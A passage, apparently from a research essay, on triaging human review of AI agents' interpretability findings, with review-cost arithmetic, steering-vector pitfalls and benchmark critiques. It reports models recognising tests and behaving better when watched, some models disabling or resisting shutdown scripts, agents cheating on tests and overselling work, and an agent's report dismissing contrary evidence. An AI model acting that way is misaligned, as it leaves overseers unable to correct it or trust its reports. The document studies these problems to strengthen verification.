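Suppose that 10% of findings get a full review, 30% get half an hour and 60% get none. The average review time per finding is 0.1 × 2.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.37 hours, about a sixth of the 2.2 hours a full review takes. In the example where generation used to take 20 hours, the speedup ceiling rises from 10.1 to 60, and the speedup with agents 50 times faster rises from 8.5 to 28.8. These figures count every finding as finished work, which is fair only if the unreviewed 60% are used where mistakes are tolerable.

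A team that receives 40 findings a week would spend 14.8 hours reviewing them, well within its 30 hours. More errors would get through, but mostly where they do little harm. The table below uses the same error and detection rates as before, with assumed losses of 1 hour per mistake in the exploratory tier, 15 hours in a building block and 100 hours in a release finding.

| Policy | Review (hours per week) | Expected loss from errors (hours per week) | Total |
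|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 181 | 181 |
| Full review of everything | 88 | 72 | 160 |
| Three tiers | 15 | 93 | 108 |

Tiered review lets through about ten wrong findings a week, compared with about five when every finding gets full review, but has the lowest overall cost. Full review would also take almost three times as many hours as the team has.

The saving depends heavily on how long release findings take to review and how common they are. If each needed two working days instead of 2.2 hours, the average review time per finding would be 1.75 hours, only a fifth less than before. The four release findings each week would take 64 hours. Release findings are probably much rarer than one in ten, though. If they made up 1% of the total, the average would be about 0.31 hours, even with two days of review for each.

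### How many findings to sample

A team still has to review some exploratory findings, or it won't notice if its agents get worse. SPC for Excel likewise says of Deming's rule that a factory that stops inspecting should still check enough parts to know that the supplier's process is stable.

If a fraction f of the findings in a tier are defective and a reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one defect is:

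1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of labels are defective and the reviewer recognises every defect, 22 reviews give a 90% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer catches only 60% of defects, the visible defect rate is 6% and the team needs 38 reviews for the same chance. This number hardly depends on the size of the tier, so 38 reviews would be enough even for a dictionary of 131,072 features. At ten minutes each, they would take a little over six hours.

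If those 38 reviews find nothing, the true defect rate is probably below 10%. But a team that expects 30% of its exploratory findings to be wrong learns nothing from seeing one defect, so it should count defects instead. It would expect to find about seven in 38 reviews, so finding 15 would be a strong sign that something had changed.

The sample has to be random. Mo's proposal adds flagged items to the random ones, which helps catch errors, but the team should leave the flagged items out when it estimates the defect rate. It should also start a new sample when it changes the agent's model or instructions, because the old defect rate may no longer apply.

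*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports a pilot study that used AI models to classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. A fact-check of 43 of these claims found that 84% needed no correction. At the same rate, about 23 of the other 143 would need correcting, but a partial check can't identify which ones.

### What banks do when a model's use changes

Banks already match the depth of review to the stakes for their statistical models, such as those that score credit. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It advises banks to judge how material a model is by its purpose and by how much depends on its output. More material models warrant more rigorous oversight. For immaterial ones, a bank may only need to keep track of them and watch for conditions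 that could make them material. The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative or agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the OCC, one of the other two agencies.

The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and recommends considering further analysis before extending a model to a new purpose. Interpretability teams should likewise assign a review tier to each use of a finding rather than to the finding itself.

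Suppose an agent reports that a feature is active when a model lies. A mistake in that label might waste an hour while a researcher is using it to decide what to study. But if the team later cites the feature's inactivity during safety tests as evidence that the model is honest, the same mistake could help a dishonest model get released. Before anyone uses the finding for the higher-stakes purpose, the team should review it again at the depth the new tier requires, along with the findings it relies on.

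Reviewing findings only once they are promoted takes much less time than reviewing everything in advance. If one in twenty of the team's 24 exploratory findings each week became a building block, re-reviewing them would take 36 minutes a week, while giving all 24 the half-hour look would take 12 hours. But this works only if the agent keeps full records even for findings that seem unimportant.

Someone also has to notice when a finding needs to move up a tier. Lan and colleagues propose graphs that record which claims depend on which others and warn people who follow a claim when one of its assumptions fails. Mo similarly wants research tools to flag everything that depends on an earlier result when that result changes. A team could use the same links in the other direction to move a finding up a tier automatically when another experiment cites it.

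Promotion could also require stronger evidence. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a platform for brain-imaging research with six levels of validation, each of which limits how strongly an agent may word its claim. A first result on held-out data counts only as an exploratory signal, and it must hold up under changes of method to reach the next level. This approach would suit circuits well, since an agent could run most of the extra tests before a person reviewed the finding.

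### Findings whose stakes nobody knows yet

When an agent reports a finding, often nobody knows how it will be used. A team can put it in the exploratory tier by default, provided the record states what nobody has checked. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that when researchers submit a paper, unchecked work passes to the reviewers, who can't reconstruct every analysis. It recommends giving them a compact map of what each conclusion depends on and what remains unverified. If someone urgently needs the finding before a review, the team can follow the Federal Reserve's advice for models that banks use before validation, which is to explain the limitations to those affected and consider restricting use.

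This default fails for some negative results, because researchers who abandon a method may never cite the finding again, so nothing triggers a promotion. Negative results that would lead researchers to abandon a line of research should therefore start as building blocks. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) suggests more broadly that science should direct scarce human verification to neglected research as well as to uncertain and consequential work.

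### Agents that choose their own tier

An agent that chooses the review tier for its own findings can avoid review by calling a finding exploratory. It may do this unintentionally, since an agent that overstates weak results may also underestimate the harm they could do. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects banks to sort their models into tiers. Its *Overview of the principles* ties the rigour and frequency of validation to a model's tier, and its *Model risk management principles for banks* adds that someone independent should reassess the tier whenever the bank revalidates the model. The PRA also expects periodic reviews of the tiering approach itself.

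An interpretability team could have a program assign each finding a review tier based on its recorded uses, and have reviewers check the tier of every finding they sample. The program would miss cases where an agent relied on an earlier finding without citing it, so reviewers of building blocks should also look for uncited assumptions.

Mo suggests lighter oversight for agents that people have already verified extensively in a domain. This fits the rule, because a good record lowers q. But in Kuhle's model, when review time is scarce and writing becomes easier, readers stop checking papers by well-regarded authors, and in the limit they verify almost nothing. A team that gives a reliable agent less review should therefore keep checking samples of its work, so that the agent's record stays up to date.

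### Rare errors with very large losses

The rule becomes unreliable when an error is very unlikely but would be disastrous. If a mistake would waste 10,000 hours and review catches 60% of mistakes, a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake gives review an expected saving of 6 hours, which justifies a full review. If the chance is three in 10,000, the expected saving is 1.8 hours, which doesn't justify one under the rule. No team could tell these two cases apart by sampling, because it would need more than 3,800 reviews just to have a 90% chance of catching one mistake at the higher rate.

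Hours are also a poor measure of the harm from releasing a dangerous model. When that harm is possible, a team should require full review, however unlikely an error seems, and avoid basing the decision on a single finding. Even two reviewers may not be enough if they check the same method. Lan and colleagues recount that two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism in a neural network, and a third study later found that both were partly right. Evidence from a second method would expose such a disagreement before a release.

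Large losses can also build up from many small ones. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods. In interpretability, thousands of exploratory labels may depend on one sparse autoencoder. Lan and colleagues note that retraining it with a different random seed can produce different features. Each label may be too minor to review, but their shared autoencoder should count as a building block from the start.

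## Using findings that nobody has verified

The speedup from tiered review depends on people being able to use unreviewed findings safely, and some uses are safer than others. If a finding only suggests where to look, a mistake in it usually does little harm. If it is part of a method whose results someone measures anyway, the measurement tends to catch the mistake. If it is a premise in an argument, the mistake can stay hidden until someone acts on the conclusion.

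### Pointers, components and premises

Automatic feature labels are useful for finding material to review. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a program that flagged training transcripts in which chosen features were unusually active. The flagged transcripts included episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. A reader can see what happened in a flagged transcript whether or not the label was right.

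Suppose one transcript in 1,000 shows a model getting around a security control, and each takes five minutes to read. A researcher reading at random would need about 83 hours, on average, to find a case. If a label flags transcripts and one flagged transcript in ten is a real case, the researcher would need about 50 minutes. The label would cut the reading time by 99% even though it is wrong nine times out of ten. If it is always wrong, the researcher might give up after twenty transcripts, losing 100 minutes.

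A search that finds nothing is riskier, because a researcher who cites it as evidence that the model did nothing wrong is assuming that the label is correct.

Researchers can use a steering direction as a component without knowing exactly what it represents, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored 0% on Anthropic's existing misalignment tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about a test and one about a real situation, and subtracted it while the model took the tests. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

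Measuring the effect also catches some basic mistakes. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) warns that a direction can detect a concept very well yet push the model the opposite way when used for steering. In that case, a team that trusted the label would steer the model the wrong way and wouldn't notice without measuring the result.

The claim that a model lacks a harmful goal is usually a premise in a larger argument. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which supports an argument that also covers what training rewards and whether the model could undermine its own assessment. Similarly, *Section 4a*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, says Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model's reckless actions were attempts to finish its tasks, not to pursue hidden goals. An unreviewed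 finding could enter arguments like these, though these two claims are not examples of that because Anthropic tested the models first.

If a claim like this is false, further tests may not reveal it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of behavioural tests can't establish what a model is like if its behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested. Even a pattern in how the test prompts are structured could be such a cue.

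One assessment can also become a premise in the next. In July 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 cited the company's earlier judgement that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and added that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. In a later card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Someone then has to recheck any argument that relied on the old rating.

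### Judging a method by its results

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has made the best-known case for using findings as components. The team originally aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. In December 2025, it announced a "pragmatic" approach that starts from a goal, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. Researchers then choose a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. They accept an incomplete explanation if the method does well on the task.

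The team drew this lesson partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It began by improving how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations, and Google DeepMind says it learned little in the first six months about whether they were useful. It learned more from proxy tasks. The team had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this mostly turned out to be false. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

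An unverified finding can start as a suggestion of where to look and later become something other work relies on. Researchers studying hallucinations found features that seemed to activate only on people or things the model had learned facts about. Steering with these features made the model invent answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or decline questions it could answer. The steering experiment tested the label by showing how the features affect the model's answers, which reading more examples could not show.

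This approach can save a lot of review. If an agent proposes fifty steering directions, a script can test all fifty on the proxy task, and a researcher needs to review only those that work. However, a result applies mainly to the model and setting in which it was measured. When Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the model's written reasoning suggested it was confused by conflicting instructions. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction.

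### When the explanation is false

A method can succeed on a proxy task even though the explanation for its success is wrong. For example, in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small Llama model whether one statement follows from another. The model never recognised contradictions. It accepted, for instance, that if Alice is married to Bob then Alice is married to Alice. A steering vector raised its accuracy on these problems from zero to 100%, which seemed to show that the vector had repaired the model's reasoning.

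But "contradiction" was the right answer to every problem they had applied the vector to. When they applied it to problems where the second statement did follow, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to many of those too. The vector had shifted the model toward that answer. Testing it on unrelated tasks, such as trivia, would not have exposed this, since "contradiction" is never an answer there. The large drop was measured in a single model with about a billion parameters, but the way they built the vector is common. They subtracted average activations on failures from those on successes, and successes and failures were associated with different answers.

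There is also a mathematical reason why an effect on behaviour doesn't identify what a direction represents. For small steering strengths, adding αv to the activations changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where J is a matrix describing how sensitive each score is to each activation. If some other direction v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then:

J(v + v₀) = Jv

Steering with v + v₀ therefore gives the same output as steering with v, and there are infinitely many such combinations. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, also compared vectors computed in two different ways. In one case, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) but led to similar sentiment scores. Two vectors that hardly affected sentiment would also have similar scores, so the mathematical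 argument is more convincing than this comparison.

Other experiments show how easily a team could settle on the wrong explanation. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering a model with features related to scheming made it more aware of being evaluated, but features related to sycophancy had about the same effect. A team that tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming was the cause. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) tested a direction that seemed to control whether a web-browsing agent made up page elements. Its effect changed consistently with the prompt format, so the direction was not specific to hallucination.

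A false explanation does little harm while a team uses the method only where it has measured the result, but it matters when the team relies on it to predict what will happen elsewhere. For example, the 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5 measures how often the steered model misbehaved. Using it to estimate how often the model would misbehave when it didn't suspect a test requires assuming that the steering removed only the suspicion. Google DeepMind says the steering direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, which could cause the bad behaviour directly. It doubts that this happened here but recommends checking for it.

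Results from later models are also hard to interpret. Hua, who has run similar experiments, notes that steering made Claude Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but had little effect on misalignment. Opus 4.5 may behave well whether or not it suspects a test. Or, as a commenter suggested to Hua, steering may make a model less willing to talk about being tested while awareness of the test still influences it. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as finding modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour in that model. Researchers can test the method on models whose true behaviour is known. Hua and colleagues trained models to act differently in tests, and steering brought out the behaviour they had trained for deployment.

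*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a June 2026 review of the pragmatic approach, broadly supports the approach but objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. Google DeepMind does warn about this, giving the example of a lie detector that passes its benchmark but misses strategic deception because it catches only explicit admissions. It advises researchers to keep trying to break their proxies and to test them on different data. This is sensible but takes researchers' time, so proxy tasks reduce the need for human judgement but don't remove it.

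### How errors combine

The more unreviewed findings an argument relies on, the less likely they are to all be correct. If each finding has a probability p of being correct and their errors are independent, the chance that all n are correct is pⁿ. Five findings that are each 80% likely to be correct have a 33% chance of all being correct (0.8⁵).

| Findings the argument needs | Each 80% likely to be right | Each 92% | Each 98% |
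|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 92% | 98% |
| 3 | 51% | 78% | 94% |
| 5 | 33% | 66% | 90% |
| 10 | 11% | 43% | 82% |

The middle column shows the results if review catches 60% of the errors in findings that are each 80% likely to be correct, and the team corrects those errors. Review doubles the chance that an argument with five findings is sound, but a third of such arguments would still contain a mistake. If the team instead combines the five findings into a method and tests it, the team will often notice a mistake because the method fails.

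Shared mistakes make an argument more reliable if it needs all five findings to be right, because the findings tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, all five are right 80% of the time. But when each of the five findings separately supports the same conclusion, shared mistakes remove most of the benefit of having five. Independent findings would all be wrong only 0.03% of the time, compared with 20% if they always fail together. Safety assessments often use evidence in this second way, by citing many different tests with reassuring results.

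### Overconfident safety assessments

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce safety research that looks convincing but is badly wrong, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They focus on what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective, or "scheming".

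Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and readings of the model's internals, and judge how much these reveal. Bowkis and colleagues start from this problem and claim that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. This seems plausible when the question is whether a model has a hidden goal, but much less so when it is whether a script used the full dataset.

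Bowkis and colleagues then argue that the errors left in agents' research will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. This is true to some extent of any reviewed work, but they also claim that training agents on human approval makes the problem worse, because it removes the errors people notice and can reward those they don't. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model taking it. The paper cites cases of current models cheating on tests and overselling unfinished work. People caught those errors, though, and the paper acknowledges that many are still fairly easy to catch, so it is more a warning about future agents than a measurement of current ones.

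Another premise is that AI outputs share mistakes, because agents often have the same weights, training data and training process. The evidence for this is better. In Kohli's experiment, nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* notes that the AI evaluators in a real assessment came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe. Human researchers also share assumptions and methods, so their work has a version of the same problem.

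Finally, Bowkis and colleagues argue that an assessment can be overconfident even when every result in it is sound. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming before anyone reads the papers. If it is, each paper has a 20% chance of being reassuring anyway, and if it isn't, all ten will be reassuring. If the papers are treated as independent, ten reassuring ones reduce the chance of scheming to about one in 88 million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that would make all ten papers reassuring about a scheming model. The chance of scheming is then about one in 180, and an eleventh paper that relied on the same theory would hardly change it.

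The same risk exists for a single tool. In Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic also used an "activation verbalizer", a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the verbalizer may make things up, but Anthropic treated a concept as solidly supported when the tool mentioned it consistently at different positions in a text. This check rules out some random errors but wouldn't catch an error the tool makes at every position.

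Most of this argument doesn't apply to low-stakes findings such as pointers and components. Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields, later experiments correct errors that nobody caught at first. They think alignment is different because a developer might release a dangerous model before discovering the mistake. But a researcher who follows a bad label to an irrelevant transcript gets feedback within minutes, and a team that tests a steering direction gets feedback in the next experiment.

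The human review bottleneck still applies when people combine low-stakes findings. A label that misses a feature's effect on the output, as seven of Parkhamchuk and Payne's fifty labels did, is a small problem by itself. But if someone used thousands of labels to calculate that "only 1% of this model's features promote deceptive language", that figure could be far too low, and adding more labels from the same pipeline wouldn't correct it.

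### Who pays for a wrong label

Even when each person is right to skip a check, the group may lose out. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of producing work with AI falls quickly, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and falls much less. Users skip verification when it costs more than they expect to lose themselves, and other people bear the rest of the risk. The paper calls the result "counterfeit utility", output that passes every visible test but doesn't do what people wanted. The amount of it is:

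X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

Here L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share of it that people have the resources to verify, and τ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the work matches what people intended.

As a rough analogy, suppose a shared library has labels for 131,072 features. If 4% of the labels are factually wrong, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, and people can check 1% of all the labels, about 5,190 wrong ones will remain unchecked.

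Suppose checking a label takes ten minutes, using a wrong one wastes an hour, and each label has a 4% chance of being wrong. A team that uses one unchecked label expects to lose 2.4 minutes, so it shouldn't spend ten minutes checking. But if twenty teams use the same label, they expect to lose a total of 48 minutes. One check would save the group time, though no single team has a reason to do it.

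Catalini and colleagues recommend treating verification as a public good, with shared records of failures so that firms don't repeat each other's mistakes. For labels, sharing failures may work better than checking in advance. If the first team that wastes an hour on a wrong label reports it at once, the other nineteen can avoid it, and the group's expected loss falls to 2.4 minutes plus the time spent writing the report. This works only if the first team notices the error and the others haven't already used the label, so labels that support several teams' experiments are still worth checking early.

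A shared library can also get worse over time. MIT Sloan, describing Catalini's work, says that unverified data builds up in systems when firms use agents without proper human checks. If developers use the library's labels to train the next labelling agent, that agent may learn the old mistakes and add its own. Catalini and colleagues compare training agents on other agents' output to photocopying a photocopy.

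Their wider forecast, of an economy with high measured output and little real value, depends on assumptions that nobody has tested in research teams, such as the assumption that having AI verify AI greatly increases the rate at which agents drift from what people want. The label library example depends only on the simpler point that whoever decides whether to check a finding suffers only a small part of the harm if it is wrong. Goodfire's shallow "validation debt" can deepen this way, because the people who rely on a label may not be the ones who chose to leave it unchecked.

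### Conditions for safe use

A team can reasonably use unreviewed findings as pointers and components if it meets three conditions. First, every finding carries a record of which checks it has passed and for what use, and the record stays with the finding when someone copies it into another document. Just marking a label "verified" would be misleading if the label predicts when a feature fires but nobody has tested it by steering.

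The team also needs a record of where each finding came from, including the agent, the data, the version of the sparse autoencoder and any earlier findings it relies on. If the autoencoder turns out to be faulty, the team can then find every affected label. The records also help people avoid overcounting evidence, since five findings from one autoencoder may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

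A finding should get the review that its new tier requires before anyone uses it in a high-stakes argument, such as the case for releasing a model. The same should apply to searches that found nothing and to new interpretations of measured results, such as reading the 8% for Sonnet 4.5 as its true rate of misbehaviour. Someone also has to review how the argument combines its findings, and look for any single assumption that, if wrong, would undermine several of them.

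## Spending researchers' time on designing checks

Researchers can design a check once and use it to score many findings instead of reviewing each one themselves. They still have to make the difficult judgements, but only once for each kind of finding.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a check takes 80 hours to design and cuts human review from 2.2 hours per finding to 0.2, which leaves time to read the result and look into anything odd. Each finding then saves two hours, so the check pays for itself after 40 findings. In general, the break-even number is:

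N = D / (r₀ − r₁)

D is the time spent on the check, and r₀ and r₁ are the review times per finding before and after the check is introduced. The 80 hours and the 0.2 hours are invented, because nobody seems to have published how long such checks take to design.

The team also has to test whether the check works. Comparing the check's verdicts with full human reviews of 20 findings would add 44 hours and raise the break-even point to 62 findings. The table spreads all 124 hours over the findings that the check scores. As before, a finding originally took 22.2 hours.

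| Findings the check scores | Researchers' hours per finding | Speedup ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 62 | 2.2 | 10.1 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 105 |

A check is therefore best suited to results that agents produce in large numbers, such as feature labels, and rarely suits a one-off claim. If a new version of the model breaks the check and researchers spend 20 hours repairing it, the check has to score ten more findings to make up for that time.

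This arithmetic assumes that the check is as good as the review it replaces. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 30% of findings are wrong and a full review catches 60% of the errors, but the check catches only 40%. If each missed error wastes 20 hours, the extra misses waste an average of 1.2 hours per finding, and the break-even point rises from 62 findings to 155. If a missed error wastes more than about 33 hours, replacing review with the check never saves time overall. But a check can also be better than a person. The human reviewers in Bai and colleagues' study mostly missed problems that show up only when someone runs the code, and a script can run it every time.

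### A popular check with a shortcut

Researchers have already designed checks for feature labels. In one, called fuzzing, a language model reads a label and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 features of GPT-2 small, stored in the online library Neuronpedia. The pipeline had cropped the passages around the feature's strongest activation, so that activation was exactly in the middle of 91.3% of the passages that activated a feature.

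This made it possible to pass the test without reading the label. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token had a mark reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that read the labels averaged 0.838. The stored runs don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code. A rule that only counted the marks, which depends less on this reconstruction, reached 0.969.

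The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few passages where it gave the wrong answer. But a scorer trained on such data could learn it. When Chen trained a small scorer without labels, it reached 83% of the score that the same design achieved with labels.

Chen repaired part of the problem by cutting passages from ordinary text at random points. On these passages, one commercial scorer's predictions of 49 features' activity correlated at 0.331 with their real activity. With the labels shuffled between features, the correlation fell to 0.013, and the best rule based only on position reached 0.015. A team could run both comparisons on any check it designs. If a wrong label, or a rule that ignores the label, scores nearly as well as the right label, the check isn't testing the label.

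### Published explanations as an answer key

Researchers can also check an agent by giving it a question that people have already answered. Haklay and colleagues did this with six circuits from the literature. GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published descriptions, and the agent's score was the share of correct matches. By this measure, the agent looked competitive with the experts.

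A published answer can be wrong or incomplete. One head labelled a "previous-token head" attended most to the previous token in only 42% of general texts. In another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, several heads didn't consistently do what the original paper described. An agent that described such a head more accurately than the paper would lose marks when graded against it.

The agent may also know the answer already. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, about the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small, it listed individual heads and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to overlook because it never mentioned recognising the task during its analyses, and most of the explanations didn't reuse the original paper's terms, though one did call a head a "name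 mover". For the box-tracking circuit, Claude showed no sign of recalling the paper but still guessed a similar algorithm.

The researchers mixed real results with shuffled ones to see how much the agent relied on its experiments. Accuracy barely changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then it fell substantially. Memory therefore can't explain the whole score, but it may partly explain why so much noise did little harm.

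Scoring by matching final answers also gives no credit for good research. Haklay and colleagues built a simpler system that read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments of its own, and it scored about as well as the agent. The agent had tested its ideas on new sentences, but this didn't count toward its score.

### Swapping heads that should do the same job

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (called KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately between two heads and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, averaged over 40 prompts. The distance between the heads is:

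distance = ½ × (change from swapping KQ + change from swapping OV)

They then tested whether heads the agent had grouped together were close to one another. For each head, a is its average distance to the rest of its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A score near 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

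| Grouping | Average silhouette score across five tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| By the agent | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| By human experts | 0.02 to 0.21 |

The test can distinguish expert groupings from random ones. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the published ones. On the fifth, the Pythia-160M circuit that contains head 2.6, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

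The test covers only attention heads, so it can't score a multilayer perceptron. More seriously, it scores the grouping but not the descriptions, so an agent that grouped the heads perfectly but described every group wrongly would score the same as one that described them correctly. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also appear interchangeable, even if they do different things. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept, and a team could reasonably use it to discard poor groupings before anyone reads the descriptions.

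### Planted answers

Researchers can avoid both memorised and mistaken answers by using models built to work in a known way. Zhong and colleagues did this with the hidden rules in their car-buying models. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) did it for circuits, using 84 small transformers. Other researchers had made these by converting short programs into network weights, then retraining the networks to look more like ordinary ones. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Because the programs are known, so is the job of each of the 163 components, which Khan and colleagues labelled by hand.

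The best agent chose the correct role tag from five options for 79% of components. Always choosing the most common tag would have been right 44% of the time. The agents were worse at describing the roles in words, with a best score of 0.59 out of 1.

Checking against a planted answer tests only the conclusion. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without their step-by-step procedure. It identified what the circuits did as often as the structured agent running the same model, but it intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the activations, and in four it worked out the task from examples without loading the model. A team that wants evidence that a component causes the behaviour needs a check that requires an intervention as well as the right answer.

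Success on planted circuits may not carry over to natural ones. The planted circuits average about two components, while those that Haklay and colleagues took from the literature have at least eight heads. Khan and colleagues tested models on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the planted circuits, got one right and seven wrong. One circuit of ten components is too small a sample to rank the models, but the result does show that a team shouldn't rely on the planted test alone.

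### Scoring feature searches on hidden texts

In SAEScientist-Bench, Tan and colleagues score a simpler kind of result, an agent's choice of the one feature that best represents a concept. The agent can try as many of its own texts as it likes, but it never sees the texts used for scoring. For the Portuguese task, these are eight Portuguese texts and twelve controls, some of which resemble the target. The benchmark has 20 such tasks and compares each submission with a feature picked by experts.

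| Score | What it checks | Best agent | Expert-picked features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Whether the feature is among the most active on texts about the concept | 75.4 | 100 |
| Activation | Whether it is more active on those texts than on the controls | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering | Whether adding it makes the model's output express the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | Average of the three | 65.8 | 85.6 |

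The activation score is 100 × (2A − 1), or zero if that is negative, where A is the chance that a random text about the concept activates the feature more than a random control does. The score doesn't measure how strong the activation is or whether the feature affects the output.

The rank score takes strength into account, but only relative to the experts' choice. If r is the submitted feature's average position when all features are sorted by activation, and r_e is the position of the experts' feature, the score is 100 × 2r_e / (r + r_e). In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a Portuguese feature with a perfect activation score but a rank score of only 3.97, which means it was about 49 times as far down the list as the experts' feature. Yet it was slightly better than the experts' feature at making the model write Portuguese. Whether this was a poor choice depends on what a researcher wants the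 feature for, so it can't be determined from an average of three scores.

For steering, a language model rates the output from 0 to 4 for how strongly it expresses the concept. The score is the gain over ordinary output or over steering in a random direction, whichever is higher, as a percentage of the four points. It doesn't count damage to the rest of the output, which Tan and colleagues record separately. In a task about property listings, Kimi K3 chose a less selective feature that steered better, but the share of degenerate outputs rose from 32.5% to 52.5%. The comparison with experts is also not quite equal, because the benchmark tunes the steering strength for agents' features but uses a preset strength for experts' features.

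The hidden texts can reveal a misreading that otherwise only a careful reviewer would notice. Claude Opus 5 once submitted a feature as "Portuguese" even though, in the model's own test, the feature had responded more to an English sentence (4.50) than to a Portuguese one (3.81). The feature's overall score was 13.9, so reviewers could see that something was wrong without reading the agent's notes.

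None of the benchmark's scores depends on what the agent writes. For a task about clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose a feature that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms in it, and its report dismissed this response as negligible. The benchmark can penalize the choice of feature but not the false statement in the report, so a team that needs the report to be right has to check it some other way.

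### What agents can do with a good score

Two studies at Anthropic show how much agents can do when a score replaces most of the human review. In both, agents looked for better ways to train models, and the score measured the trained model's behaviour, much like the proxy tasks that Google DeepMind recommends. Neither study measured interpretability findings.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the April 2026 study, in which nine agents worked on training a strong model with only a weak model's supervision. On the study's scale, 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

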